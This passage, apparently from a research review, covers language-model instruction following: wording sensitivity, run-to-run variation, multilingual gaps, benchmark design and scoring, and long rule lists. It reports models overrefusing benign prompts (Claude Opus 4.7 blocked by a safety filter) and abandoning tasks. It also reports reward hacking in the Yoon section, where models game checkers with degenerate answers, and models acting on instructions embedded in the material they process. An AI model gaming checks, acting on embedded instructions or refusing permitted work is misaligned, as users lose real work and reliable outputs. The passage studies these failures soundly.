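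Some apparently trivial changes caused failures. In a preliminary test with Qwen3-8B, raising a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many answers fail, although the new limit was looser. When Dong and colleagues asked two small Qwen models how confident they were of following a prompt, their stated confidence predicted success hardly better than chance.

### Different ways to ask for eight words

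Because IFEval++ changes several things at once, it cannot show which features of a sentence cause trouble. A narrower audit changed only the wording of the requirement. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, wrote 100 short tasks and asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They phrased the limit in six ways and collected three answers to every combination. These are the average results for eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

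| Wording, where N is the number of words | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

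Two of the negative versions did about as well as the plain one, so negative phrasing alone does not explain the pattern. Length and word order also matter. In a further test with nine models, the plain instruction succeeded 54.9% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a longer positive sentence and 36.7% for one that put the number at the end.

The worst wording in the study, "Use no word count except N", succeeded only 18.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first under the plain wording but fifth under this one, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first. Among pairs of models with a clear order under both wordings, 24.1% swapped places. A ranking based on one wording may partly reflect how well each model handles that wording.

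The instructions were much less confusing to people. Five annotators read each version, and they judged that it required exactly N words at least 90% of the time. All five annotators read "Your answer should have no length other than N words" that way, but that wording still lowered the models' success rate by 12 percentage points.

Phrasing an instruction with "avoid" instead of positively reduced success less when the target was easier. Success fell from 89.4% to 80.6% for answers of 8 to 12 words, and from 77.4% to 44.3% for using a keyword exactly once. With JSON, a format for structured data, "avoid" did better than the positive version, at 20.6% against 13.1%, so no single phrasing is always safest.

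Counting is a narrow test, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have lowered its scores. But codebooks contain many rules with "except" and "other than", so a researcher could reasonably word such a rule in two or three ways and check whether the labels change.

### Running the same prompt again

Some differences between a model's answers to two wordings would have appeared even if the wording had stayed the same. A model calculates a probability for every possible next word and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At 0, the model always picks the most probable word, but its answers can still vary because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on which other requests they are processing at the same time.

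Such tiny differences matter only when a choice is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that they had a significant effect on words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost none on words with a probability near 0 or 1. A label may therefore change from one run to the next if the model gives "protest" and "demonstration" about the same probability, but it should stay the same if one is much more likely.

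Many researchers can no longer choose a temperature of 0. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models, including the GPT-5 family, do not support the setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts it, but it has no effect, so a researcher could report a temperature of 0 that was never applied. Because GPT-5 does not support the setting, some of its failures on IFEval++ may have been ordinary variation between runs.

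Average scores usually vary little between temperature settings or repeated runs. *M-GATE* (2026) compared a temperature of 0 with the default setting for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on grammar and translation, and the average scores differed by at most 0.017. In *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025), the scores of several open models at temperature 0 had a standard deviation of at most 0.008 over five runs.

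Individual labels vary more than average scores, because gains and losses cancel out in an average. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) had three models label arguments three times each, and each model gave the same label on all three runs for only 81% to 89% of items. Agreement with human coders can also vary between runs. In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.363 to 0.468 over ten runs of the same task.

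Verdicts are even less stable when the choice is close. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on that question. Setting the temperature to 0 made the verdicts more consistent, but some still changed.

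Yagubyan chose pairs of answers similar in quality, so verdicts on most real comparisons should vary less. The order of the two answers also changed at random between trials, and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour whichever came first, so part of the variation came from the order. The instability was concentrated in a minority of questions. For each model, 8 of the 29 questions had more than 20% of verdicts against the majority, while at least 8 others had none.

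*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compares the effects of repeating and rewording a prompt for a single model that labelled scientific questions. Kappa was between 0.90 and 0.95 when the model ran the same prompt again, and about 0.70 when the prompt was reworded to mean the same thing. It fell to about 0.56 when neutral codes replaced the category names while the definitions stayed the same, another sign that models rely partly on the names. Repeating a prompt is a poor test of whether the labels depend on its wording, because a model can consistently give one answer to one version and a different answer to another.

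### Instructions inside the text

A letter to a council may end "please reply by Friday", and a survey response may be a question. A human coder knows that these sentences are part of the material. A language model receives the instructions and the material as one stretch of text, and it may act on a sentence it was supposed to label or edit. For example, a model asked to correct the spelling in "What is the captial of France?" might reply "Paris".

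Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, measured this with harmless texts that themselves looked like tasks, such as mathematics problems and requests for computer code. They asked models to rewrite, proofread, translate or change the style of these texts. Even the most advanced models of early 2025 often failed to do what the user wanted, and telling them explicitly which part was the instruction did not always prevent the mistake.

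Those models are out of date, and the benchmark covers editing, not labelling. Errors may be harder to notice in labelling, because a model swayed by a sentence in a speech still returns an ordinary-looking label, whereas a model that answers a question instead of translating it is obviously wrong. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model's labels with human ones on texts that contain questions or requests.

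### Other languages

Translating a prompt should not change the task, but models generally follow instructions best in English and other languages with a lot of training text. *MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2023 and 2024 in 23 languages. GPT-4o averaged 84.9% in the languages with the most resources, such as French and Japanese, and 71.2% in those with the fewest. It scored 39.5% in Quechua.

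The gap has narrowed for the strongest models. Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicIFEval*, translated IFEval prompts into 14 languages of South Asia and had native speakers check them. The table compares the share of prompts for which each model met every constraint:

| Model | English | Average of 14 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.9% |
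| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.6% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6% | 38.2% |

English scores poorly predict scores in other languages. The two Llama models are 10 points apart in English and 34 points apart in the other languages. Scores also vary among those other languages. GPT-5, for example, scored 92.8% in Hindi but 80.4% in Sanskrit.

Some of the measured gap comes from tests that don't suit the language. An instruction to write in capital letters makes no sense in a script without them, and a required opening word may not fit another language's word order. Jayakumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which machine-translated tests understated models' accuracy by 7% to 22% compared with tests adapted to each language. They adapted their own prompts, so this problem should be smaller in their results.

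Language may affect how well a model understands the instruction as well as how well it writes the answer. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *IFMTBench*, a translation benchmark, that a model that can follow a glossary requirement written in English may not understand one in Japanese or Korean equally well. When Jayakumar and colleagues asked in Hindi for answers in English, the average score across their models was 28 points lower than with English prompts.

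Writing the instructions in English can help a weak model, though stronger models have less to gain. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average from 31.5% to 52.7% in the languages with the fewest resources but made almost no difference in those with the most. These benchmarks mostly test the form of an answer, so a researcher labeling speeches in Tamil would still need Tamil-speaking coders to check a sample, even if the codebook has worked well in English.

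## What instruction-following benchmarks measure

Developers often report how well a new model follows instructions as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of marking the answers. In the most widely used ones, a program checks whether the answers meet explicit conditions, such as a word limit. A high score is good evidence that a model can meet such conditions but weak evidence that its answers are useful. On one such benchmark, the models that met the most conditions tended to give the worst answers.

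### How a program marks an answer

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the IFEval benchmark in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* because human readers are slow and expensive, and a model that grades other models may be wrong. Two readers can also disagree about whether an answer has "a funny tone", but not about whether it has 25 sentences.

IFEval's 25 types of condition cover length, keywords, letter case, punctuation and format. Zhou and colleagues wrote the 541 prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen conditions to ordinary requests. They used a language model to find illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to reword the remaining prompts. Then they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

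In one prompt, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, where and in what year, using fewer than 487 words. The reply shown in the paper gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. The program checks only the word count, so it passes this reply and would also have passed one of the same length that named the wrong person or left out the year.

Exact matching can be too strict. If a prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake", a model may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text make the match fail. IFEval therefore also has a loose score. The program makes eight versions of each answer by removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line in every combination, and records a pass if any version meets the condition. An answer can then pass despite an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but an answer that is slightly too long can pass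 too. GPT-4 met every condition in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

### Why IFBench uses unfamiliar conditions

By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned the benchmark's 25 types of condition without learning to follow new ones. Developers had some incentive to train for the test, and the technical report on Nemotron-4 340B describes generating training data from IFEval's list of condition types.

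IFBench tests models on 58 new types of condition that a response must meet. Its 300 prompts are based on unpublished requests from real ChatGPT users, and people checked that each request made sense with its condition. For example, a response may have to contain two statements for every question, end every sentence with an emoji, include at least ten palindromes, or start each sentence with the last word of the previous one. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, strong models at the time, scored below 50%.

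Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the models had adapted to one test. The low scores alone do not prove this, because many of the new conditions are also harder. For example, fitting ten palindromes into a letter can be harder than writing it without commas.

Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, a model practised IFEval's types of condition with different numbers from those in the test, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a model that had practised with the test's own range. So even when the model had practised a type of condition, part of what it learned was tied to particular numbers. Models that practised with a wider range than the test's scored as well as those that practised with the same range, and often higher.

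### Scores in 2026

IFBench scores have risen a great deal since then. In May 2026 Ai2 (2026), the research institute that developed the benchmark, published these results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models:

| Model | IFBench score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
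| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku | 54.3% to 58.6% |

The ranking differs from rankings of general ability. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 57, and GPT-5.5 scored 60. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that precise instruction following has little in common with the coding and tool use that most labs focus on in training, so this training rarely improves it.

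Ai2 presented IFBench as not yet saturated, meaning that it still distinguished between the best models. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its index "due to saturation". The company still runs IFBench on new models, and according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers 294 questions five times.

The best IFBench score has barely changed since May. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. None of the three is from Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models led the Intelligence Index in June.

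### Realistic instructions

A company that builds an assistant on a language model is more likely to give it several pages of directions about its tone, its output format and the software it may use than to ask for ten palindromes in a letter. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) took such directions from 50 real applications, including the coding tool Cursor, and combined them with user requests that a model drafted and people rewrote. The resulting 707 prompts average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints.

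A program checks some of these constraints, and GPT-4o judges those that require understanding the answer. Some constraints need both. For example, to check the length of an abstract, GPT-4o finds the abstract and a program then counts its words.

No model did well. The highest share of individual constraints met was 59.8%, by o1-mini, and the highest share of prompts with every constraint met was 27.2%, by QwQ-32B. GPT-4o met only 58.5% of the constraints here, though it had scored 87.0% on IFEval. On prompts longer than 6,000 words, almost no answers met every constraint. These models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are long out of date, so we can infer little about current models from their scores.

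GPT-4o met 58.0% of the plainly stated constraints but only 35.1% of those that applied only under certain conditions, such as a constraint on answers over 100 words. When Qi and colleagues rewrote the conditional constraints that four of the models had broken so that they always applied, more than 30% of the failures disappeared. In those cases, the model could follow the constraint but had apparently not recognised that it applied.

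*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 1,645 expert-written prompts, each with up to 20 yes-or-no criteria. A judge model, o3-mini, checks the answer against each criterion, and the answer passes only if it meets them all. GPT-5 passed 77.9% on average and Gemini 3 Pro 74.7%, though newer models have replaced both. GPT-5 did best on single requests with six or more instructions (86.9%). It did worse when instructions came from earlier in the conversation (73.9%) or from the developer's standing directions (72.8%).

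AdvancedIF probably understates how well GPT-5 handles ordinary requests, because the experts tried each prompt on a language model and kept it only if that model failed. The scores also depend on how o3-mini judges the responses. He, Li and colleagues trained a separate judge for their training experiments because an off-the-shelf model did not give the best results.

### Single constraints and whole answers

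These benchmarks count success in two ways:

constraint score = constraints met / all constraints

whole-answer score = answers that meet every constraint / all answers

The share of constraints met and the share of answers that meet every constraint can rank models differently. Suppose two models each answer ten prompts, and each prompt has ten constraints. The first model breaks one constraint in every answer, so it scores 90% on constraints and 0% on whole answers. The second breaks every constraint in two answers and none in the other eight, so it scores 80% on both.

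| Benchmark and model | Constraints per prompt | Constraints met | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, GPT-4 | about 1.5 | 83.6% | 76.9% |
| IFEval, PaLM 2 S | about 1.5 | 55.8% | 43.1% |
| AgentIF, o1-mini | 11.9 | 59.8% | 26.9% |
| AgentIF, QwQ-32B | 11.9 | 58.1% | 27.2% |

PaLM 2 S, a small Google model from 2023, met a smaller share of constraints than o1-mini but met every constraint in a prompt much more often, because its prompts had so few. A whole-answer score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of constraints per prompt. The difference between 27.2% on AgentIF and 77.9% on AdvancedIF is not good evidence of progress, partly for this reason and partly because the two benchmarks used different prompts, judges and generations of models.

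Failures also cluster in certain prompts. If o1-mini had an independent 59.8% chance of meeting each constraint, it would meet all of them in a twelve-constraint prompt only about 0.2% of the time (0.598¹²). It met every constraint in 26.9% of prompts. This is partly because some prompts have fewer constraints and the count excludes conditional rules that did not apply, but probably also because some prompts were much easier than others.

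Whether to score whole answers or individual constraints depends on how the answers will be used. If a single fault would stop another program from reading the answer, only answers that meet every constraint are useful. If an editor can add a missing heading in seconds, the share of constraints met better reflects the answer's usefulness. Both scores give the same weight to a missing heading and a missing argument.

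### High scores for poor answers

IFEval and IFBench do not grade how well an answer deals with the request. Pyatkin and colleagues found that small models trained with the checking program as the reward can neglect the request. One training prompt contained a mathematics problem about a flower shop's profits and asked for at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and several unrelated words, including "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model ignored the problem and wrote the required words in bold over and over. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way raised its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6 but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model assesses general quality, from 33.5 to 21.3.

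Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in frontier models in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They gave each model's IFBench answers two scores. Constraint satisfaction is the share of prompts for which the program passes the model's answer under the loose rule. Response quality is a 1-to-10 rating of how well the answer addresses the request, averaged over three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

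Among the models that Yoon and colleagues compared, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. All the models got high ratings when they received the requests alone, so the difference was not because some were worse at answering questions. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, and the largest drops were among the models that satisfied the most constraints.

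In one of the clearest examples, DeepSeek V4 Pro received only the request and wrote a full explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, its whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges rated this reply 2.00, but IFBench counts it as a complete success.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since nobody can write a good recipe without repeating a word. The judges also could not allow for the constraint, because they rated the answers against the request alone. They were asked to consider depth and creativity too, which counts against any short answer. But including five numbers in an explanation is easy, so these objections do not excuse DeepSeek's reply.

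Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Yoon and colleagues found signs of it in OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In all three pairs they compared, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. That training also covered other tasks, so the checking program may not be the only cause.

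Yoon and colleagues isolated the cause better in a controlled experiment. They trained three small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on about 95,000 prompts with the checking program as the only reward. They trained two of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of five set-ups. On average, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100. Response quality, now rated by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

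Quality also fell, by 1.26 points on average, on prompts where the model had satisfied the constraint both before and after training. Difficult constraints cannot explain that fall, because the untrained model had met the same constraints with better answers. For one prompt, the model had to say what a piece of Python code did without using any word more than five times. The untrained model met this limit with a three-sentence explanation, and the trained model met it by answering only "config".

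### Correcting the reward

Yoon and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out what the reward leaves out. For a request x, a constraint c and an answer y,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The left side is the probability of the answer given both the request and the constraint. On the right, p(c | y, x) is the probability that the answer satisfies the constraint, which the checking program can settle. The next term, p(y | x), is the probability of the answer given the request alone. The denominator is the same for every answer, so it does not affect which one is best. The best answer is therefore the one with the highest value of

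log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

A reward based only on the checking program covers the first term and ignores the second. With invented probabilities, three answers to a request for an explanation with exactly five numbers might compare as follows:

| Answer | p(c given y, x) | p(y given x) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation with seven numbers | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Full explanation with five numbers | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
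| Five numbers and nothing else | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

The program gives the second and third answers the same reward. The product is a thousand times higher for the explanation than for the bare list of numbers, because such a list is a very unlikely reply to the request.

The mathematics is sound, but using it as a reward also assumes that more probable answers are better. That assumption fails if training simply pushes the probability up. When Yoon and colleagues added a bonus for probable answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model began to repeat phrases, and repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens (words or parts of words), and response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

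Their method, CALIF, therefore rewards a range of probabilities. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it. The researchers then calculate each answer's average log-probability per token, given the request alone. The result for the answer written with the constraint is the lower limit, ℓ₀, and the result for the other answer is the upper limit, ℓ₁. During training, the model produces new answers, and v is the share of constraints that an answer meets.

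| Average log-probability of the new answer | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | v | It may answer the request less well than the original model did |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | v + 0.1, if v is above 0 | It is about as natural a reply as the original model's |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 | It may be repetitive |

(If ℓ₀ happens to be higher than ℓ₁, the reward is v up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.)

These are the averages over the five set-ups:

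| | Constraint satisfaction (out of 100) | Response quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checking program alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction without lowering quality. On prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with the checking program alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. In tests with the smallest model, quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16 without the lower limit and to 3.51 without the upper one.

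Yoon and colleagues also tested the trained models on three benchmarks with broader criteria, including AdvancedIF. CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checking program alone did so in 14. Training models to meet checkable conditions had often made them worse at following other instructions.

Another option is to add a second model's rating to the reward. When Pyatkin and colleagues did this, their model's AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but its IFBench score fell back to 30. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, a reward that included a larger judge model's ratings gave somewhat better response quality than CALIF but lower constraint satisfaction. CALIF also takes less compute, because it needs no judge. However, it relies on the original model already answering the request well, and the experiments included no large models.

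### The case for checking by program

Most of these problems concern answers that pass. A failing result is usually easier to trust. A 70-word answer breaks a 50-word limit, whatever its other merits. Such failures may matter most to software that has to read a model's output.

Checking by program also costs almost nothing once the answers exist, so Artificial Analysis can afford to run each model five times. Anyone can apply the same program to the same answers years later and get the same result. But AgentIF and AdvancedIF depend on GPT-4o and o3-mini as judges, so replacing those models could change the scores even if the answers stayed the same. Checking by program also avoids two biases that researchers have to guard against in judge models, which are favoring a particular style and favoring answers from the judge's own developer.

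The designers still decide which conditions to include. *LIFT* (2026) points out that such tests tend to leave out requirements about content and usually apply their constraints to the whole answer. Most of them would not cover a request to mention the cost only in the second paragraph, for example.

The simplest remedy is to report answer quality alongside the program's score, as Yoon and colleagues did. Readers could then see whether a model had met the constraints by giving up on the request.

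### What the scores say about labelling texts

These benchmarks have little in common with text judgement tasks, though both may restrict the form of the answer. IFEval includes an instruction to answer with one of several given options, and IFBench has a version that also forbids any explanation. These instructions correspond to the line "Answer with the label only" in a codebook prompt. Halterman and Keith's tests of small models showed that a model can return valid labels and still apply the codebook badly.

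Satisfying the constraint should rarely make a single-label answer worse, because the researcher wants a short reply anyway. The conflict between following the constraint and answering well matters more for summaries, edits and comments on students' essays, where a model that has learned to satisfy a checking program may keep to the word limit but leave out the substance.

AgentIF's results on conditional rules are more relevant to labelling, because codebooks contain many such rules. For example, if a codebook has a rule for sentences that praise one party and criticise another, the coder has to recognise such a sentence before applying the rule. The tested models often failed to recognise when a rule applied. A current model may do much better, but we couldn't tell from its IFBench score.

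Two results for recent models suggest that IFBench is a poor way to choose a model for labeling text, though the labeling result comes from only one dataset. When Nakamura and colleagues tested models on text about political violence in Pakistan, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed with the original labels about equally well. On IFBench, however, GPT-5.5 scored at least 17 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the closest relatives of Opus 4.6 among the models that Ai2 listed.

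## How many instructions a model can follow at once

Many instruction-following benchmarks attach only one to three constraints to a request, while a style guide or a detailed codebook may contain dozens of rules. How many rules a model can follow at once depends heavily on the kind of rule. In tests from 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote reports that included about 99% of 5,000 required keywords. But when a short text had to meet seven rules of mixed kinds, the model broke at least one more than half the time.

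### The arithmetic of joint success

Suppose a model keeps each rule with probability p, and a failure on one rule makes a failure on another no more or less likely. Then

probability of keeping all n rules = pⁿ

| Chance of keeping each rule | All 10 rules | All 40 rules | All 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 92% |

To keep all 80 rules in 95% of answers, a model would have to keep each one about 99.94% of the time.

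This calculation suits work in which every rule applies to every answer, such as editing articles to match a style guide. But most rules in a codebook cover only special cases. If only three of its 80 rules bear on a particular speech, a model that applies each rule correctly 98% of the time will get all three right for about 94% of such speeches. The model also has to recognise which three apply, and the models tested on AgentIF often failed to do that.

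The rate at which a model follows every rule can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Adding rules usually makes a model less likely to follow each one, which lowers the rate below a prediction based on rules tested one at a time. Failures also tend to occur together, which raises the rate. For example, an answer with one sentence too many breaks every rule that depends on the number of sentences.

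### Up to a dozen rules

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the success rate for each rule falls as more rules are added. It added between one and ten compatible rules to each of 216 writing tasks from IFEval, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. A program checked whether the model followed each one.

GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, kept 94% of rules when it received one at a time and 85% when it received ten, according to figures Kutomanov takes from the study. The formula raises the per-rule rate to the tenth power, which gives a 54% chance of keeping all ten rules at the 94% rate and a 20% chance at the 85% rate. GPT-4o actually kept all ten rules 21% of the time.

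The same thing happened across six models. When Harada and colleagues multiplied rates measured with one rule per prompt, their predictions for ten rules were off by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 2 points when they used rates measured in prompts with ten rules. The formula therefore works well in this setting, but only if the rates are measured with all the rules in the prompt.

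Few people have a success rate for every rule at every list length. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression in which the only input is the number of rules:

probability of keeping all n rules = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × n))

They estimated a and b separately for each model. Because b is negative, each added rule reduces the odds of complete success by the same proportion. The curve predicted results for ten rules to within about 2 points on average, including for combinations of rules it had not been fitted to. When they fitted it only to prompts with up to five rules, its average error at ten rules rose to 15 points. The curve is therefore useful for estimating results between tested list lengths, but unreliable far beyond them.

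An average curve can also hide one rule that the model follows very poorly. In a similar test with computer code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a line-length limit 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five other style rules.

#### Newer models and harder rules

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 rules drawn from 36 types. A prompt might ask for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, with no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters and several required words. The share of answers that met every rule fell below half at seven rules for GPT-5.5, six for Claude Opus 4.7, four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three or fewer for the other twelve models.

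These are difficult rules, and on average the models failed 29% of prompts that had only one rule. Some scores may also be too low because Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 often left out the tags meant to mark the start and end of the answer. The program then scored everything they had written, including any reasoning, which could break several rules at once.

The kind of rule made a large difference. Across all list lengths, the models avoided a banned word 90% of the time and included required words 80% of the time, but wrote the right number of paragraphs only 40% of the time. As lists grew, the success rate for rules about structure fell from its initial level twice as fast as the rate for rules about words and letters. A model has to include a required word only once, whereas it has to keep track of a word count until the last sentence.

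Vasileva found that failures on different rules were only weakly related. The average correlation between pairs was 0.07, and the strongest links were between rules that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. This seems to conflict with the results for eight rules, where the models followed 41% of the rules on average and all eight in 5.7% of answers. If they followed each rule independently 41% of the time, they would follow all eight in less than 0.1% of answers (0.41⁸).

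Much of the gap probably comes from averaging strong and weak models. If half the models kept each rule 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the average would be 50%. With eight rules, the formula would give a 0.4% chance of an answer meeting them all, but about 22% of answers would. Anyone using the formula needs the rates for their particular model.

A model's repeated attempts at the same prompt were far from independent. With five attempts at each prompt, the share of prompts on which at least one attempt met every rule rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points for three models. If the attempts had been independent, that share would have risen by more than 50 points. Some combinations of rules were apparently too hard for a model no matter how often it tried.

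Long lists are also more likely to contain rules that contradict each other. Vasileva tested how models respond to these conflicts with 444 impossible prompts, such as one that banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". The models included the required word 73% of the time and never kept the ban. Someone who adds a rule to a long list may therefore disable an older one without noticing.

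### Hundreds and thousands of keywords

Much longer lists are possible if every rule is of the same simple kind. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must contain between 10 and 500 given words. The words come from American companies' annual filings. The paper tested 20 models, with five different samples of words at each list length.

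The best model included 68% of the words when there were 500. Success fell in three typical patterns:

| Pattern | What happened as the list grew | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, then a marked decline | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 |
| Linear | A steady decline | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Exponential | A steep early fall, levelling off at 7% to 15% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout |

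Newer models have replaced all of these. The scores are also per word, not per report, so "nearly perfect" can be misleading. If a model included each of 150 words 99% of the time and its failures were independent, it would include all of them in only about 22% of its reports.

Most errors in long lists were omissions. When given 500 required words, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 for every one it included in a slightly wrong form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". The researchers asked again when a model refused or returned a bare list of words or incoherent text, so the scores cover only reports that passed this filter. The quality of these reports could still suffer. With 500 required words, o3 wrote about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword.

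Models have since improved so much at this task that newer ones score 100% with 500 words. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI applications, repeated the test and published *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first confirmed the earlier results with three of the original models, then extended the vocabulary to 10,000 words to make the test harder.

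GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip at 4,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words in a list of 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half of a list of 2,000.

With the longest lists, the models often failed in ways other than forgetting words. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the report was impractical. Gemini 3.1 Pro could use its whole output limit on reasoning and write almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 refused many prompts, apparently because some combinations of words triggered a safety filter, so Arize had to remove suspicious words from the vocabulary.

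Arize concludes that very long instruction files are now practical, but concedes that including words is only a stand-in for following other instructions. Vasileva's results suggest that it is a poor one, since required words were among the rules for which compliance fell least when rules were combined. GPT-5.5's 99% also means that it left out about 50 of the 5,000 words, and breaking 50 rules in a legal or medical document could matter a great deal.

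### Eighty rules for one essay

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested lists that were partly mixed. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules were always the same: a range for the word count, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of answers without a single violation:

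| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

The share of perfect essays falls much faster than the formula predicts from the shortest lists. None of the 160 essays Claude Sonnet 5 wrote with 80 rules was perfect. If it had kept each rule as reliably as it did with ten, it would have written a perfect essay 60% of the time with 80 rules and 77% of the time with 40.

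Part of the reason may be that the essay itself becomes harder to write. A short essay has little room for dozens of required words, so a skilled human writer might fail too.

Eliav presented the same rules as plain lines, continuous prose, a table, and markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists). No format was best for every model. Qwen 35B usually kept slightly more rules with plain lines than with markdown. With 80 rules, the share that Gemini 3.5 Flash kept was 10.7 percentage points lower with prose than with plain lines, and 15 points lower with a table. Many of its failed answers contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model checking the rules.

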